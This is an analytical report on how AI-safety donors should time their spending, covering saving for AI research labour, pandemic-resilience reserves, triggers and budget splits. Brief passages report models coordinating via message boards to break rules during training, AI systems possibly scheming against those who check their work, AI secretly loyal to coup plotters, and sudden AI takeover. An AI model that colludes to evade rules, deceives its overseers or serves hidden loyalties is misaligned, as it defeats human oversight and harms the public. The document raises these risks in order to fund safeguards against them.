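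MacAskill and Davidson think that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow greatly, plausibly by 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have allowed for AI's effects. They also think that if an intelligence explosion lasts months or years, donors can still pay for work after AGI arrives, and they argue that donors should spend most of their money during that period.

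AI labour would also remove a limit on how fast organisations can grow. A research group that wants to become ten times larger has to find, train and supervise ten times as many people. If AI systems can fully replace those people, the group can rent more AI systems instead. Donors could then direct AI researchers to subjects that companies neglect. MacAskill and Davidson call this "differential intellectual development", and their examples include biodefence, information security, the study of what happens inside AI models, and armchair subjects such as population ethics.

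Forethought also expects prices to shift. Once AI labour is cheap, donors who adapt faster than large institutions may temporarily find what it calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Another concern is that only a small elite might get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Paying for wider access would be an obvious use for saved money.

They have serious doubts about saving. New donors may fund the best opportunities first, and the opportunities in a richer world may be worse. Overspending may attract grifters or distort the field. A donor's values may also drift over a long wait, so they discussed giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. MacAskill worries most that donors may learn to give large sums well only by trying things in the real world, one after another. If so, AI thinking would not speed up that learning, and the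 whole argument for saving might fail.

### Five per cent or half

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, who saw the draft and wrote the reply for the funding platform Manifund, proposed 30–50%.

Even 5% of the $167 billion stake the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025 is about $8.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year until the end of 2029. The Foundation has recently been approving grants at a rate of about $1.5 billion a year, so it would have to give almost twice as fast as it does now even if it followed MacAskill's advice to save nearly everything. Under Carol N's range, it would give $16 billion to $27 billion a year, at least ten times what donors gave to AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

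According to Carol N, MacAskill estimated that the good opportunities available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The funder with $100 million could spend it all on them in one year. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, which makes sense because a small donor won't run out of good projects.

Carol N thought that donors could usefully spend more than an extra few hundred million a year. Her example was American elections, on which she expected people to spend $20 billion in 2026 and probably much more in 2028. But that total doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. American charities also can't legally pay for candidates' campaigns, so the example is more useful to individual donors than to the OpenAI Foundation.

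### Returns of 10 to 100 times

An investment has to return 115% a year to grow tenfold in three years, and 151% a year to grow a hundredfold in five. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, so tenfold growth would make it worth $3.8 trillion, and hundredfold growth would make it worth $38 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. This could happen if AI took over most paid work, AI companies kept much of the profit, and governments let them.

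A reader of Carol N's essay objected that if such returns were easy to get, everyone in a position to save should instead start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. This is a good reply to anyone who counts on tenfold growth, but a weaker one to MacAskill, who is betting that investors are wrong about AI in particular. A donor can make that bet by buying shares, without any skill at trading.

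The average return can also be far from the most likely result. If an investment has a 10% chance of growing a hundredfold and a 90% chance of losing half its value, its average return is just over tenfold, but a donor who waited would most likely have half as much to give. If the investment did grow a hundredfold, everyone else who had bought the same shares would have made the same gain.

### Other donors hold the same shares

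Carol N's main argument starts from that last point. The future donors who expect transformative AI mostly hold AI shares already. If a donor has D dollars, other donors have F dollars to give, and both sums grow by a factor g, the donor's share of funding is

gD / (gF + gD) = D / (F + D)

Investment growth doesn't increase a donor's share of funding if other donors' investments grow equally fast. In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors who were going to give $100 billion a year will have $1 trillion a year to give. The donor's share will be about 1%, the same as if nobody's investments had grown.

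The $100 billion a year in this example is too high for AI safety alone, since it matches the top of Ransohoff's range for giving to all causes. More importantly, the example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of funding, which is true only if returns are logarithmic (η = 1 in Merton's rule).

For a donor who is small compared with the others, waiting multiplies the value of a dollar by

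a × g^(1−η) / n^η

The factor by which other people's yearly giving grows, not counting investment growth, is n. The factor by which AI makes research money more useful, at the same total level of spending, is a. The table assumes that everyone's investments grow tenfold and that AI changes nothing else, so a is 1.

| Rise in other giving, before investment growth | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
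| 4 times | 0.25 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 17 times (Chuzeville's rise from 2027 to 2028) | 0.06 | 0.77 | 3.6 |
| 100 times (Carol N's example) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

Spending now is better wherever the figure is below 1. With η = 1, Carol N is right in every row except those where AI multiplies the usefulness of research money by at least the factor by which other giving rises. With η = 0.2, MacAskill is right in every row.

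His claim about hiring is therefore more important than his claim about returns. If donors can always rent more AI researchers, a large budget may do nearly as much good per dollar as a small one, and η will be low. If good projects still depend on a few experienced people, η will stay high and a large influx of money will lower the value of everyone's savings. The table uses the same η for both dates, though η may well fall as AI improves. If it does, the answer also depends on how productive the first AI researchers are, and there is little evidence about that yet.

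### Whether the money will still matter

In *AI #181*, Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He advised people who expect an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible on making it go well. He agreed that a donor might make a lot of money by waiting, but thought that by then everyone would be dead, people would have lost control, or people would be winning. If they were winning, he thought, funding would be abundant and the best opportunities would have passed.

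MacAskill's plan depends on a period between those outcomes, when people are still in charge, AI labour is for sale and money is still scarce. Saving can be the better choice even if such a period is unlikely. If there is a 30% chance of it and investments grow tenfold, each dollar saved becomes an expected three dollars spent during that period. Saving is then better than spending now if a dollar spent in that period achieves more than a third as much as a dollar spent today.

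Mowshowitz's claim that funding will be abundant is a stronger objection to saving. If returns are logarithmic and other giving rises fourfold, then with the same 30% chance, AI would have to make research money about 13 times as useful to justify saving. That is possible, but a donor should want some evidence for it before holding back most of its budget.

Mowshowitz allowed for hedging across different futures and for personal savings. He also objected that investing in AI, if it has any effect, speeds up the danger. This effect would be small for the funder with $100 million, particularly if the funder bought existing shares from other investors, because the company would then receive none of the money.

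One commenter on Carol N's essay attributed the disagreement to the two men's different goals. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering toward the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction. Someone with that view might learn how to steer toward those futures during the intelligence explosion. Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hardly mentioned risk in the podcast. A donor who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe should therefore give MacAskill's conclusion less weight than a donor who shares his goals should.

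### What AI research labour buys in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

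A higher success rate lowers the cost of finished work even if the price of AI doesn't change. If each attempt costs c dollars of AI and k dollars of a person's time to check, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of a finished task is

(c + k) / p

Suppose a three-hour task would cost $600 if a researcher did it. The AI costs $50 per attempt, and checking the result takes the researcher half an hour, which costs $100.

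| Share of attempts that succeed | AI at $50 an attempt | AI free | AI at $500 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | $652 | $435 | $2,609 |
| 46% | $326 | $217 | $1,304 |
| 79% | $190 | $127 | $759 |

At these prices, using AI went from costing slightly more than the researcher in March to about half as much in October. Making the AI free would cut the October cost by only a third, since most of that cost is the researcher's time. Cheaper AI therefore won't make research nearly free unless checking also becomes much cheaper. A failed attempt that nobody catches can cost more than any of these amounts.

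Safety organisations could also spend a lot on AI labour now. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. If each of the roughly 1,100 people counted in the field in September 2025 used that much, the yearly bill would be $660 million, about 40% of what donors gave to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. Most of these people probably couldn't use that much AI as well as OpenAI's staff do, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. But a funder who thinks AI labour will be valuable in 2029 can start paying for it in 2027 to find out which organisations use it well.

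Even theoretical work has started to benefit from AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth studies agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Mowshowitz reports that, as of August, Wentworth had found Claude meaningfully sped up this work, but only for the past few months. This is one researcher's impression, but people might have expected AI to help with this kind of research last.

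### How much money AI labour could absorb

One estimate of the money available for AI safety philanthropy is almost $100 billion, and the same source cites another person's estimate of about $40 billion. According to the first estimate, nonprofits use about $1 billion a year. The pool is roughly 30 times what donors could spend on those organisations, and there are few promising proposals for spending the rest.

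Only two uses of money seemed able to absorb almost unlimited sums: buying AI labour for safety research during an intelligence explosion, and buying control of distant galaxies afterwards. The second would be possible only if today's property rights survive and wealth can buy such things. In the estimate, buying galaxies ranked below ordinary AI safety grants at current levels of spending. It was unclear whether donors could spend even $10 billion well on AI labour.

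It still recommended spending more now. The remaining unfunded projects are several times worse than the average funded one, and doubling the field's yearly spending might halve the value of the next dollar again. But if donors will later have more money than they can use, a mediocre grant today does little to reduce what they can fund later.

The field as a whole can save most of its money and still spend much more than it does now, even if its investments earn ordinary returns. Giving $1 billion a year for eight years, starting now, requires only about $2 billion today if investments double every year, and $6.4 billion if they return 7% a year. Donors who doubled their giving to $2 billion a year would need $12.8 billion at the 7% return. That would leave 87% of a $100 billion pool for AI labour, or 68% of a $40 billion pool.

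This reasoning applies only to donors who expect to receive some of the new money or whose plans are closely tied to it. The funder with $100 million can't spend the Anthropic founders' shares, but if those founders are likely to pay for AI labour later, this funder doesn't have to save for it too.

How well a huge budget would work also depends on whether AI systems can make good use of more computing power on a single problem. In Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November, James Tillman considered a model trained on problems that use at most 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reasons. Depending on the training method, extra tokens might stop helping beyond that limit, or the model might keep improving at a million or even a billion tokens. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

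If extra computing power stops helping with a problem after some point, a donor with ten times the money can only buy work on more problems. If it keeps helping, which is called compute extrapolation, the donor can also pay for much deeper work on one hard problem, so returns may diminish more slowly. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easiest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward. In much alignment research, a model can't recognise such steps.

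### Access to models and computing power

Saved money can buy AI labour only if someone will sell it. The price may rise a great deal, because AI companies will want the computing power it runs on for their own research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that computing power could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. He expected robots in the chip supply chain to bring prices down again eventually, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the world would be deep into the period of rapid change by then.

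If the price of chip time rose tenfold, a donor whose investments had also grown tenfold could buy only as many hours on the same chips as before, and would gain only from using a better model. Shares in chip makers or AI companies offer some protection that cash doesn't, since they might rise for the same reason as the price of chip time.

Long contracts would also offer protection. Anthropic signed a 20-year, $9.1 billion agreement with Riot Platforms for 191 megawatts, according to Mowshowitz. On the same terms, $100 million would cover only about two megawatts. A small funder would probably do better to buy a few years of computing time for particular research groups, or to negotiate access with a company in advance.

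The best models may not be for sale even at a high price. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its new model, Astra, and paused internal uses that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It still planned a wide release, but outsiders had to wait. It offered a specialised model for cybersecurity work only to authorised users. These precautions are sensible and would become more common as models grew more dangerous. In a fast takeoff, a delay of a few months might take up most of the time in which outside researchers hoped to use the new system.

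### Work that still needs human judgement

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, listed in Forethought's *Our research*) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. More money is likely to help some of these more than others. AI agents can run many experiments in parallel, and people can often check the results. Conceptual research is about what developers should aim for and how they could achieve it, so someone has to judge whether the arguments are good. Direct work on the most advanced models has to happen inside the companies that own them, so outside donors can't simply pay for it.

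*Can we safely automate alignment research?* also describes experimental alignment research as similar to normal science, but warns that some other alignment work may be unusually hard to evaluate. It considers the hope that companies will solve this problem anyway, because they want to automate many other kinds of work. In an intelligence explosion, a solution may come too late, when much of the available time has gone or the AI systems are more likely to be scheming against the people who check their work.

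A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research has a lasting advantage over alignment research. Companies can measure progress in capabilities by revenue, and later by the output of chips and electricity, but progress in alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong. A company can also recover from a failed capabilities project, but might not get a second chance after an alignment failure. If this is right, buying equal amounts of AI labour for both kinds of research would leave alignment further behind.

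Toby Ord pointed out in the Forethought newsletter that much recent AI progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can verify. He thought that performance on other problems might level off, even with unlimited computing power.

Redwood Research and Anthropic have tried to measure some of this ability with the Conceptual Reasoning Index. It tests how well models judge conceptual arguments, whether their answers are consistent, and how they reason about decision theory. Mowshowitz considered it a decent way to compare current models but doubted that it would be accurate for models that exceed human ability, because its tasks depend on matching human judgements. A donor relying on AI to do research would most need the index to be accurate for those models.

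David Demitri Africa recommended that funders of research on formalising ideas about alignment stop paying for implementation capacity and pay instead for experienced researchers who know what is worth doing, and for the infrastructure they need. AI can suggest ways of putting an idea into mathematics, but a person still has to decide whether the mathematics captures the original concern, and Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. As carrying out research becomes cheap, people who can make such judgements become more valuable. Sudden improvements in AI judgement could quickly make this advice obsolete, so funders who follow it should watch for them, as Africa does.

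### Trusting the workers

Saving for AI labour also assumes that the AI systems will do honest work. Carol N objected to waiting until AI is much better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, saying this sounds like letting AI take over. MacAskill had suggested that a donor might even let an aligned AI run a foundation. A donor could do that safely only if researchers had already solved much of the problem the money was supposed to solve.

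Hiring AI researchers for separate, checkable tasks is less risky than giving them control of the budget. But companies have already failed to notice what large groups of agents were doing. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI spent months training models that were using message boards to coordinate ways of breaking the rules. A donor buying the work of thousands of agents would probably have less insight into them than OpenAI had into its models. Good ways of supervising AI researchers are therefore worth funding before donors start buying their labour on a large scale.

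### What has to exist beforehand

MacAskill's argument includes some early spending. According to Carol N, he distinguished between ordinary donations, investing money for later, and spending now to give more effectively at the crucial time, and he thought the last would often look best. Carol N replied that this isn't very different from ordinary giving, because a grant for a new organisation's current work also gives it time to establish itself.

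This reply is persuasive when the organisation will still be useful once AI does most of the research. An organisation that knows which questions matter and has a good record of checking AI work could quickly make use of $100 million of computing time. One that mainly employs people to write experimental code might have little to offer by then. By this argument, Coefficient Giving's large grants to established groups are worth more if those groups are learning to direct AI systems.

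Making more grants now also lets donors study the results and improve their later grants. That partly answers MacAskill's worry that some learning takes calendar time. A foundation that gives 5% of its money before 2030 might still learn enough if it spreads the money over several rounds and evaluates each one before the next. If it waits until 2029 to start, it will have to make its largest grants with almost no experience.

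*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, recommends more technical preparations: collecting data for useful tasks, making it easier for people to adopt AI tools, and securing computing power for important research. To train an AI reviewer on experts' judgments of alignment proposals, for example, someone would first have to collect those judgments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that general AI progress limits how much anyone can speed up a particular tool, but they think even a small gain in time could be decisive.

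### Resilience may become the slower of the two

AI labour will not shorten every project by the same amount. If a project contains A months of work that AI can speed up by a factor of s, and B months that it can't, the total becomes

A / s + B

The durations below are hypothetical, and they assume that AI makes the first part ten times as fast.

| Project | Months AI can shorten | Months it can't | Lead time today | Lead time with AI |
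|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme of alignment experiments | 30 | 6 | 36 months | 9 months |
| Finding and fixing flaws in hospital software | 10 | 2 | 12 months | 3 months |
| Respirator production line | 3 | 12 | 15 months | 12.3 months |
| Three successive crop trials | 3 | 33 | 36 months | 33.3 months |

With one year of warning, the funder could wait for the warning before starting the alignment programme but would have to start the production line beforehand, even though the alignment programme takes more than twice as long today. Making AI a hundred times faster instead of ten would save less than another month on either of the last two projects. For these examples, the usual advice to fund alignment early and resilience late would be backwards.

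The Bundibugyo outbreak shows the limits of what AI research labour can speed up. A perfect vaccine design on the first day would have saved only part of the 199 days before efficacy testing began, because researchers would still have had to make the doses and test them on people. AI might help researchers plan a better trial or write an application for approval in an afternoon, but officials would still need the trial results.

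Attackers may face fewer of these delays. Mowshowitz reported in August that AI had created viruses that don't exist in nature, though these ones seem harmless. If AI cuts the time needed to design pathogens more than the time needed to produce protective equipment, cheap research labour makes an early stockpile more valuable.

Digital resilience is closer to alignment research, because AI can do much of the work on a computer. OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity model helped find previously unknown flaws in popular open-source software, including part of the Chrome browser. Hospitals still have to test and install the fixes, so a funder can postpone more of the search for flaws than of the preparation for installing fixes. The same models may help attackers, which limits how long anyone can safely wait.

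Robots could eventually speed up building work too. Mowshowitz noted claims that robotics companies had solved how to handle objects and now needed models that could respond fast enough. He guessed that robots would soon be useful in many new places but would take a few years to spread. Cotra's advice to build physical stockpiles early therefore still looks right.

The case for postponing alignment research is weaker than it looks in the table, because the nine-month programme may produce nothing useful if the AI systems doing the experiments are untrustworthy or nobody can judge their conclusions. A funder can postpone routine experiments with more confidence than the work needed to supervise them. Respirators are easier to check, because anyone with the right equipment can test whether they filter air, whoever designed them.

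### Problems that later AI can't be left to solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argued that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. The challenges include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to seize resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. They argued that people can't always leave such problems to future AI systems and should prepare for some of them now.

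Before saving money to buy AI research on a problem later, a donor can ask whether capable AI will be available before the relevant decision, whether the people in charge will use it, and whether there will be time to act on its advice. Waiting could be a mistake even for population ethics, where nobody has to build anything and future AI may reason better than people do now. If companies create millions of digital beings within a few months, governments may settle how to treat them before anyone has paid for AI to study the question.

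Work to prevent coups fails the same test more clearly. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in another paper listed by Forethought, warn that company leaders or officials might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could also build AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. If plotters controlled the most capable AI, their opponents could not buy equally capable labour, however much money they had saved. The safeguards Davidson and his colleagues propose include auditing systems for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most advanced AI among several groups. Companies and governments would have to adopt these safeguards while they can still enforce them on the people they are meant to restrain.

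## A resilience reserve compared with research now

A funder could hold some of its money in reserve for resilience and spend it when a warning sign it chose in advance appears. By then the funder would know more about the danger and could choose equipment to suit it. But the reserve does no good if the sign never appears, or if it appears after suppliers have run out.

### When holding money beats buying now

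Suppose the funder can either buy a resilience measure this year or hold the money for it. Holding is better if

q × G × f × k > s × d

The left side is the expected benefit of a dollar held in reserve, and the right side is the expected benefit of a dollar spent now.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of a recognised warning at least as long as the lead time | To be found |
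| G | Growth of the money while it waits | 1.31 (four years at 7%) |
| f | Share of the money the funder can spend in time | 0.5 |
| k | What a dollar achieves after the warning, relative to now | 1 |
| s | Chance that a purchase made now is ready in time | 0.97 |
| d | Share of its protection still working when the danger arrives | 1 or 0.45 |

With these values, the left side is 0.66 × q. If the protection lasts, the right side is 0.97, so q would have to be 1.48 for the two sides to be equal. Because q is a probability, it can't be higher than 1, so buying now is better however reliable the warning is.

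The case for waiting is stronger when equipment decays. Equipment that loses protection at a continuous rate of 20% a year retains 45% of it after four years (e^−0.8), and the funder then needs a 67% chance of a warning to justify waiting.

| Case | Chance of warning needed |
|---|---|
| Protection lasts, money earns 7% | 1.48 (impossible) |
| Protection decays 20% a year | 0.67 |
| Protection lasts, money triples | 0.65 |
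| Protection decays 20% a year, prices double after the warning | 1.33 (impossible) |
| Protection decays 20% a year, funder can spend 90% in time | 0.37 |

A reserve therefore makes most sense for short-lived goods from a supplier who can deliver quickly at a known price. High investment returns also help, but multiplying the average return by the average chance of warning can overstate how much. Suppose AI shares triple before a fast takeoff, where the chance of a usable warning is 20%, and stay flat before a slow one, where it is 80%. If the two cases are equally likely, the money grows by an average factor of 2 and the average chance of warning is 0.5, which multiply to 1. The correct average of q × G is only 0.7, because the money grows most when a usable warning is least likely.

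The inequality also leaves out some benefits on each side. Respirators bought now would protect people in an ordinary epidemic before transformative AI arrives. Money that stays unspent might still do some good afterwards, if people survive and charity still matters.

### Three takeoffs

f depends on how long the warning lasts. The table below assumes that if suppliers have spare capacity, a funder can spend 80% of its reserve with two years of warning and 30% with six months. If suppliers first need a year to build a production line, the table assumes the funder can spend 50% with two years of warning and nothing with six months. Each figure in the table is what a dollar achieves relative to a dollar of fully working protection bought today.

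| Use of the dollar | Two years of warning | Six months | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, suppliers have spare capacity | 1.05 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Reserve, suppliers must build a line | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Bought now, protection lasts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Bought now, protection decays 20% a year | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If the three takeoffs are equally likely, a reserve with ready suppliers is worth 0.48 on average, slightly more than buying goods that decay and half as much as buying goods that last. Without ready suppliers, the average falls to 0.22. These assumptions about spending are fairly generous, since in Cook and Corlouer's model, funders could spend only 10% of their money with six months of warning.

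In a sudden takeover, only preparations already in place can help, and even those may not help much, because respirators wouldn't stop an AI system that had already taken control of power grids and armies. A funder who mainly fears a sudden takeover should therefore look first at alignment research and at defences that would make one harder.

### What emergency money bought in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic gives some evidence about how quickly a reserve could be spent. Fast Grants, a programme for COVID-19 research, launched about ten days after its founders had the idea. Their account, *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), reports that scientists could apply in under half an hour and that the first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks. The US National Institutes of Health typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application.

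In 2020 the founders raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, with 20 reviewers and four part-time staff. In a later survey, 64% of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped their work up by a few months. Recipients have a reason to speak well of a funder, and the founders thought most of them might have found money eventually. The founders' best guess was that the programme brought some important work forward by about six months.

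Fast Grants mostly helped people who were ready to start. Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research programme and already be working on COVID-19. One grant supported a saliva test at Yale, and others helped increase American sequencing of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. Drug trials went worse. University ethics boards were slow to approve them, and very few took place. The founders say their programme didn't change the vaccine timeline. The Moderna and BioNTech vaccines used a stabilised form of the virus's spike protein, which scientists had developed with government grants made before 2020.

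The US government tried the same thing on a far larger scale with Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, officials had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of the year. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and the government took on some of the risk of failure. Health workers gave the first authorised doses on 14 December.

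This speed meant paying for vaccines that might fail or arrive late. WGCU (2021) reported that Moderna received $955 million, AstraZeneca $1.2 billion and Novavax $1.6 billion. By the end of January 2021, only the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines had emergency authorisation in the United States. Someone spending a reserve in a hurry should expect to back several candidates and lose money on some.

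Making the doses took longer than signing contracts for them. By 31 January, the two authorised producers had released 63.7 million doses, or 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. GAO found that one factory waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week. By 1 April the government had bought 1.2 billion doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), but many had not yet been made. A funder estimating f should count only the goods that will arrive in time, even if it can sign contracts for more.

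Shortages can also lower k by raising prices. If the price of a respirator rises fivefold, k is 0.2, and no reserve in the example is worth holding. COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, sold for far less than their estimated value. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues put the price of a course in 2022 at less than $60 and its value to society at $6,200. They argue that political pressure makes it hard for governments to pay a lucrative price during a pandemic. Buyers had to wait for doses instead, and nine months after the first approvals, vaccination rates were still below 50% worldwide and below 8% in Africa. More money in a reserve wouldn't have sped up vaccination much unless it had paid for factories earlier.

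### An economic model of buying ahead

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) also models the choice between buying now and waiting. It compares building vaccine factories and stocking supplies in advance with investing as fast as possible once a pandemic starts. The advance programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would let the world make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months.

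They estimated that buying ahead would bring a net benefit of $735 billion, over $500 billion more than waiting. They expect a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 only about once in 105 years, but they put average losses from pandemics at $712 billion a year, and buying ahead would cut the time needed to complete a vaccination campaign by more than half.

A funder can pay for maintenance instead of letting equipment decay, which changes the reserve inequality. At $5 billion a year, upkeep costs about 8% of the original price, so four years of it add a third to the cost. Each dollar then buys 0.73 of lasting protection (0.97 / 1.33), compared with 0.44 if the equipment decays. The chance of warning needed to justify a reserve rises from 0.67 to 1.11, so even certain warning would not justify one. Other equipment may cost more to maintain than vaccine factories, but a funder should check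 that cost before treating decay as a reason to wait.

The model includes the risk that vaccines fail, but it does not cover AI. It also counts the worldwide benefits of a programme hundreds of times larger than the $100 million fund. A small funder could pay for only a fraction of one factory, or for work to persuade governments to build the rest. Governments may need persuading, because each country gains when others invest first and compete less for vaccines later. Even so, Glennerster and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain $61 billion by acting alone.

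### Triggers and false alarms

A trigger is a written condition for spending the reserve. It should name a measurement, a threshold and someone outside the fund who reports the result, so that the trustees don't have to argue about what counts as a warning when they need to act quickly.

Good triggers for AI are hard to write. Suppose that in 2025 a fund had chosen "AI doubles the pace of progress at a leading company" as its trigger. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic was roughly a doubling, but the AI Futures Project put AI's own contribution at a factor of only 1.7. The trustees would have disagreed about whether the trigger had been met.

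The chance q has at least three parts. There might be a 70% chance that there is enough warning of the danger, an 80% chance that the trigger detects it, and an 80% chance that the trustees act in time. Multiplying these gives q = 0.45, well below the 0.67 needed for goods that decay, even though each part sounds fairly reliable.

Trustees also need to know how sure they should be that an alarm is real before they spend the reserve. Suppose that keeping the reserve after a false alarm is worth 60% as much as spending it on a real one, because a later warning may still come. If the reserve buys things that are useless after a false alarm, such as emergency shifts at a monitoring laboratory, the trustees should spend it when the alarm is at least 38% likely to be real. If it buys equipment that would keep 45% of its value for a later danger, the threshold falls to 13%.

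A resilience fund can set a lower threshold for spending on durable goods than on emergency services. It could also release the money in steps, paying for deposits and staff training after a weak signal and for the main order after a stronger one. Resilience funds probably need separate triggers for AI progress and for outbreaks. AI progress could trigger spending on general protection such as respirators, but not on a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified.

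### Assets and suppliers

A reserve held in private AI shares may grow quickly and still provide less money in an emergency than a safer fund. Suppose the shares triple in four years but the funder can sell only a fifth of them in time. Each dollar invested then provides about 60 cents for the emergency (G × f = 0.6). A safer fund that earns 3% a year grows by only 13% over the same period, but if the funder can spend 80% of it in time, each dollar provides about 90 cents. The shares become the better choice if the funder can sell more than about 30% of them in time.

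A funder could borrow against its shares instead of selling them, but lenders might withdraw the offer if the warning caused a crash. Selling some shares beforehand, and keeping enough cash for the orders that must be placed first, would be safer. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders have more reason to do this than a funder whose money is already in bonds.

To secure supply, the funder can use advance contracts, in which it pays a manufacturer a fee now and the manufacturer promises to deliver a set quantity at a set price after a trigger. If fees take 10% of the reserve and raise the share it can spend in time from 50% to 90%, the value of the reserve rises from 0.66 × q to 1.06 × q. Even for durable goods, the break-even chance of warning falls from 1.48 to 0.91.

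Some companies want a promise of later purchases more than money up front. Moncef Slaoui, Operation Warp Speed's chief adviser, told WGCU that Pfizer accepted all the financial risk of developing its vaccine but wanted to be sure of a market if it worked. Economists call such a promise pull funding, because the funder pays for results, and they call grants for labour and materials push funding. According to Glennerster and colleagues, pull funding suits products that a funder can specify exactly, while push funding suits basic research. A charity offering pull funding has to be able to pay if the product succeeds, so it needs a reserve or a reliable source of later income.

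Governments can also delay deliveries under a private contract. Under the Defense Production Act, American agencies can require companies to fill certain orders first, and by December 2020 they had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. A charity that ordered from the same suppliers might have had to wait past its agreed delivery date. A charity could reduce this risk by using suppliers in several countries or by agreeing beforehand to deliver through a government programme.

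### Splitting $100 million

The same inputs can be used to divide $100 million between research now (R), resilience capacity now (C) and a reserve (H). Capacity here includes trained staff, small stocks and arrangements with suppliers, all of which are in place whether or not a warning comes. One way to score a split is

0.7√R + w × [(1 − q)√(pC) + q√(pC + gH)]

Research has a 70% chance of being in time. The share of capacity that works when needed is p = s × d. After a usable warning, each dollar in reserve buys g = G × f × k dollars' worth of protection. The weight w is how much good resilience does relative to research when both get the same amount of money and are in time. Because of the square roots, four times the money does twice as much good.

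The base case assumes w = 1, an even chance of a usable warning, 7% returns and capacity that decays by 20% a year. The funder can spend 80% of its reserve in time because its spending on capacity has prepared the suppliers.

| Change from the base case | Research now | Capacity now | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $52m | $34m | $14m |
| 20% chance of warning | $53m | $47m | $0 |
| 80% chance of warning | $41m | $4m | $55m |
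| Funder can spend only half the reserve in time | $53m | $47m | $0 |
| Capacity doesn't decay | $34m | $66m | $0 |
| Money triples | $40m | $13m | $47m |
| Resilience half as valuable (w = 0.5) | $81m | $13m | $5m |
| Resilience twice as valuable (w = 2) | $21m | $56m | $23m |

The value of resilience relative to research, w, changes the split most. As w rises from 0.5 to 2, research funding falls from $81 million to $21 million. The chance of a warning has little effect on research funding but largely determines how resilience money is divided between capacity and the reserve. In this model, the reserve gets nothing unless q × g is greater than p, which is the original inequality.

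The base-case split looks even partly because the square roots make returns diminish. If every dollar did as much good as the last, the funder would put everything into research, which has a value of 0.70 per dollar, against 0.52 for the reserve and 0.44 for capacity. If capacity also didn't decay, its value would be 0.97 and it would get all the money instead. Since $100 million is small next to what others spend on AI safety, returns to the funder's research may fall more slowly than the square root implies. The funder should probably favour its best option more strongly than the table does.

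### Resilient foods compared with AGI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) tries to estimate something like w. It compares preparing to produce resilient foods with funding AGI safety, which is broadly what this report calls alignment research. Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

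The paper uses a Monte Carlo model with 32,000 samples, in two versions. The first takes its inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes and from Denkenberger's earlier work. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, chose the inputs for the second. The table gives the average inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning, research and development | $80m | $40m |
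| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
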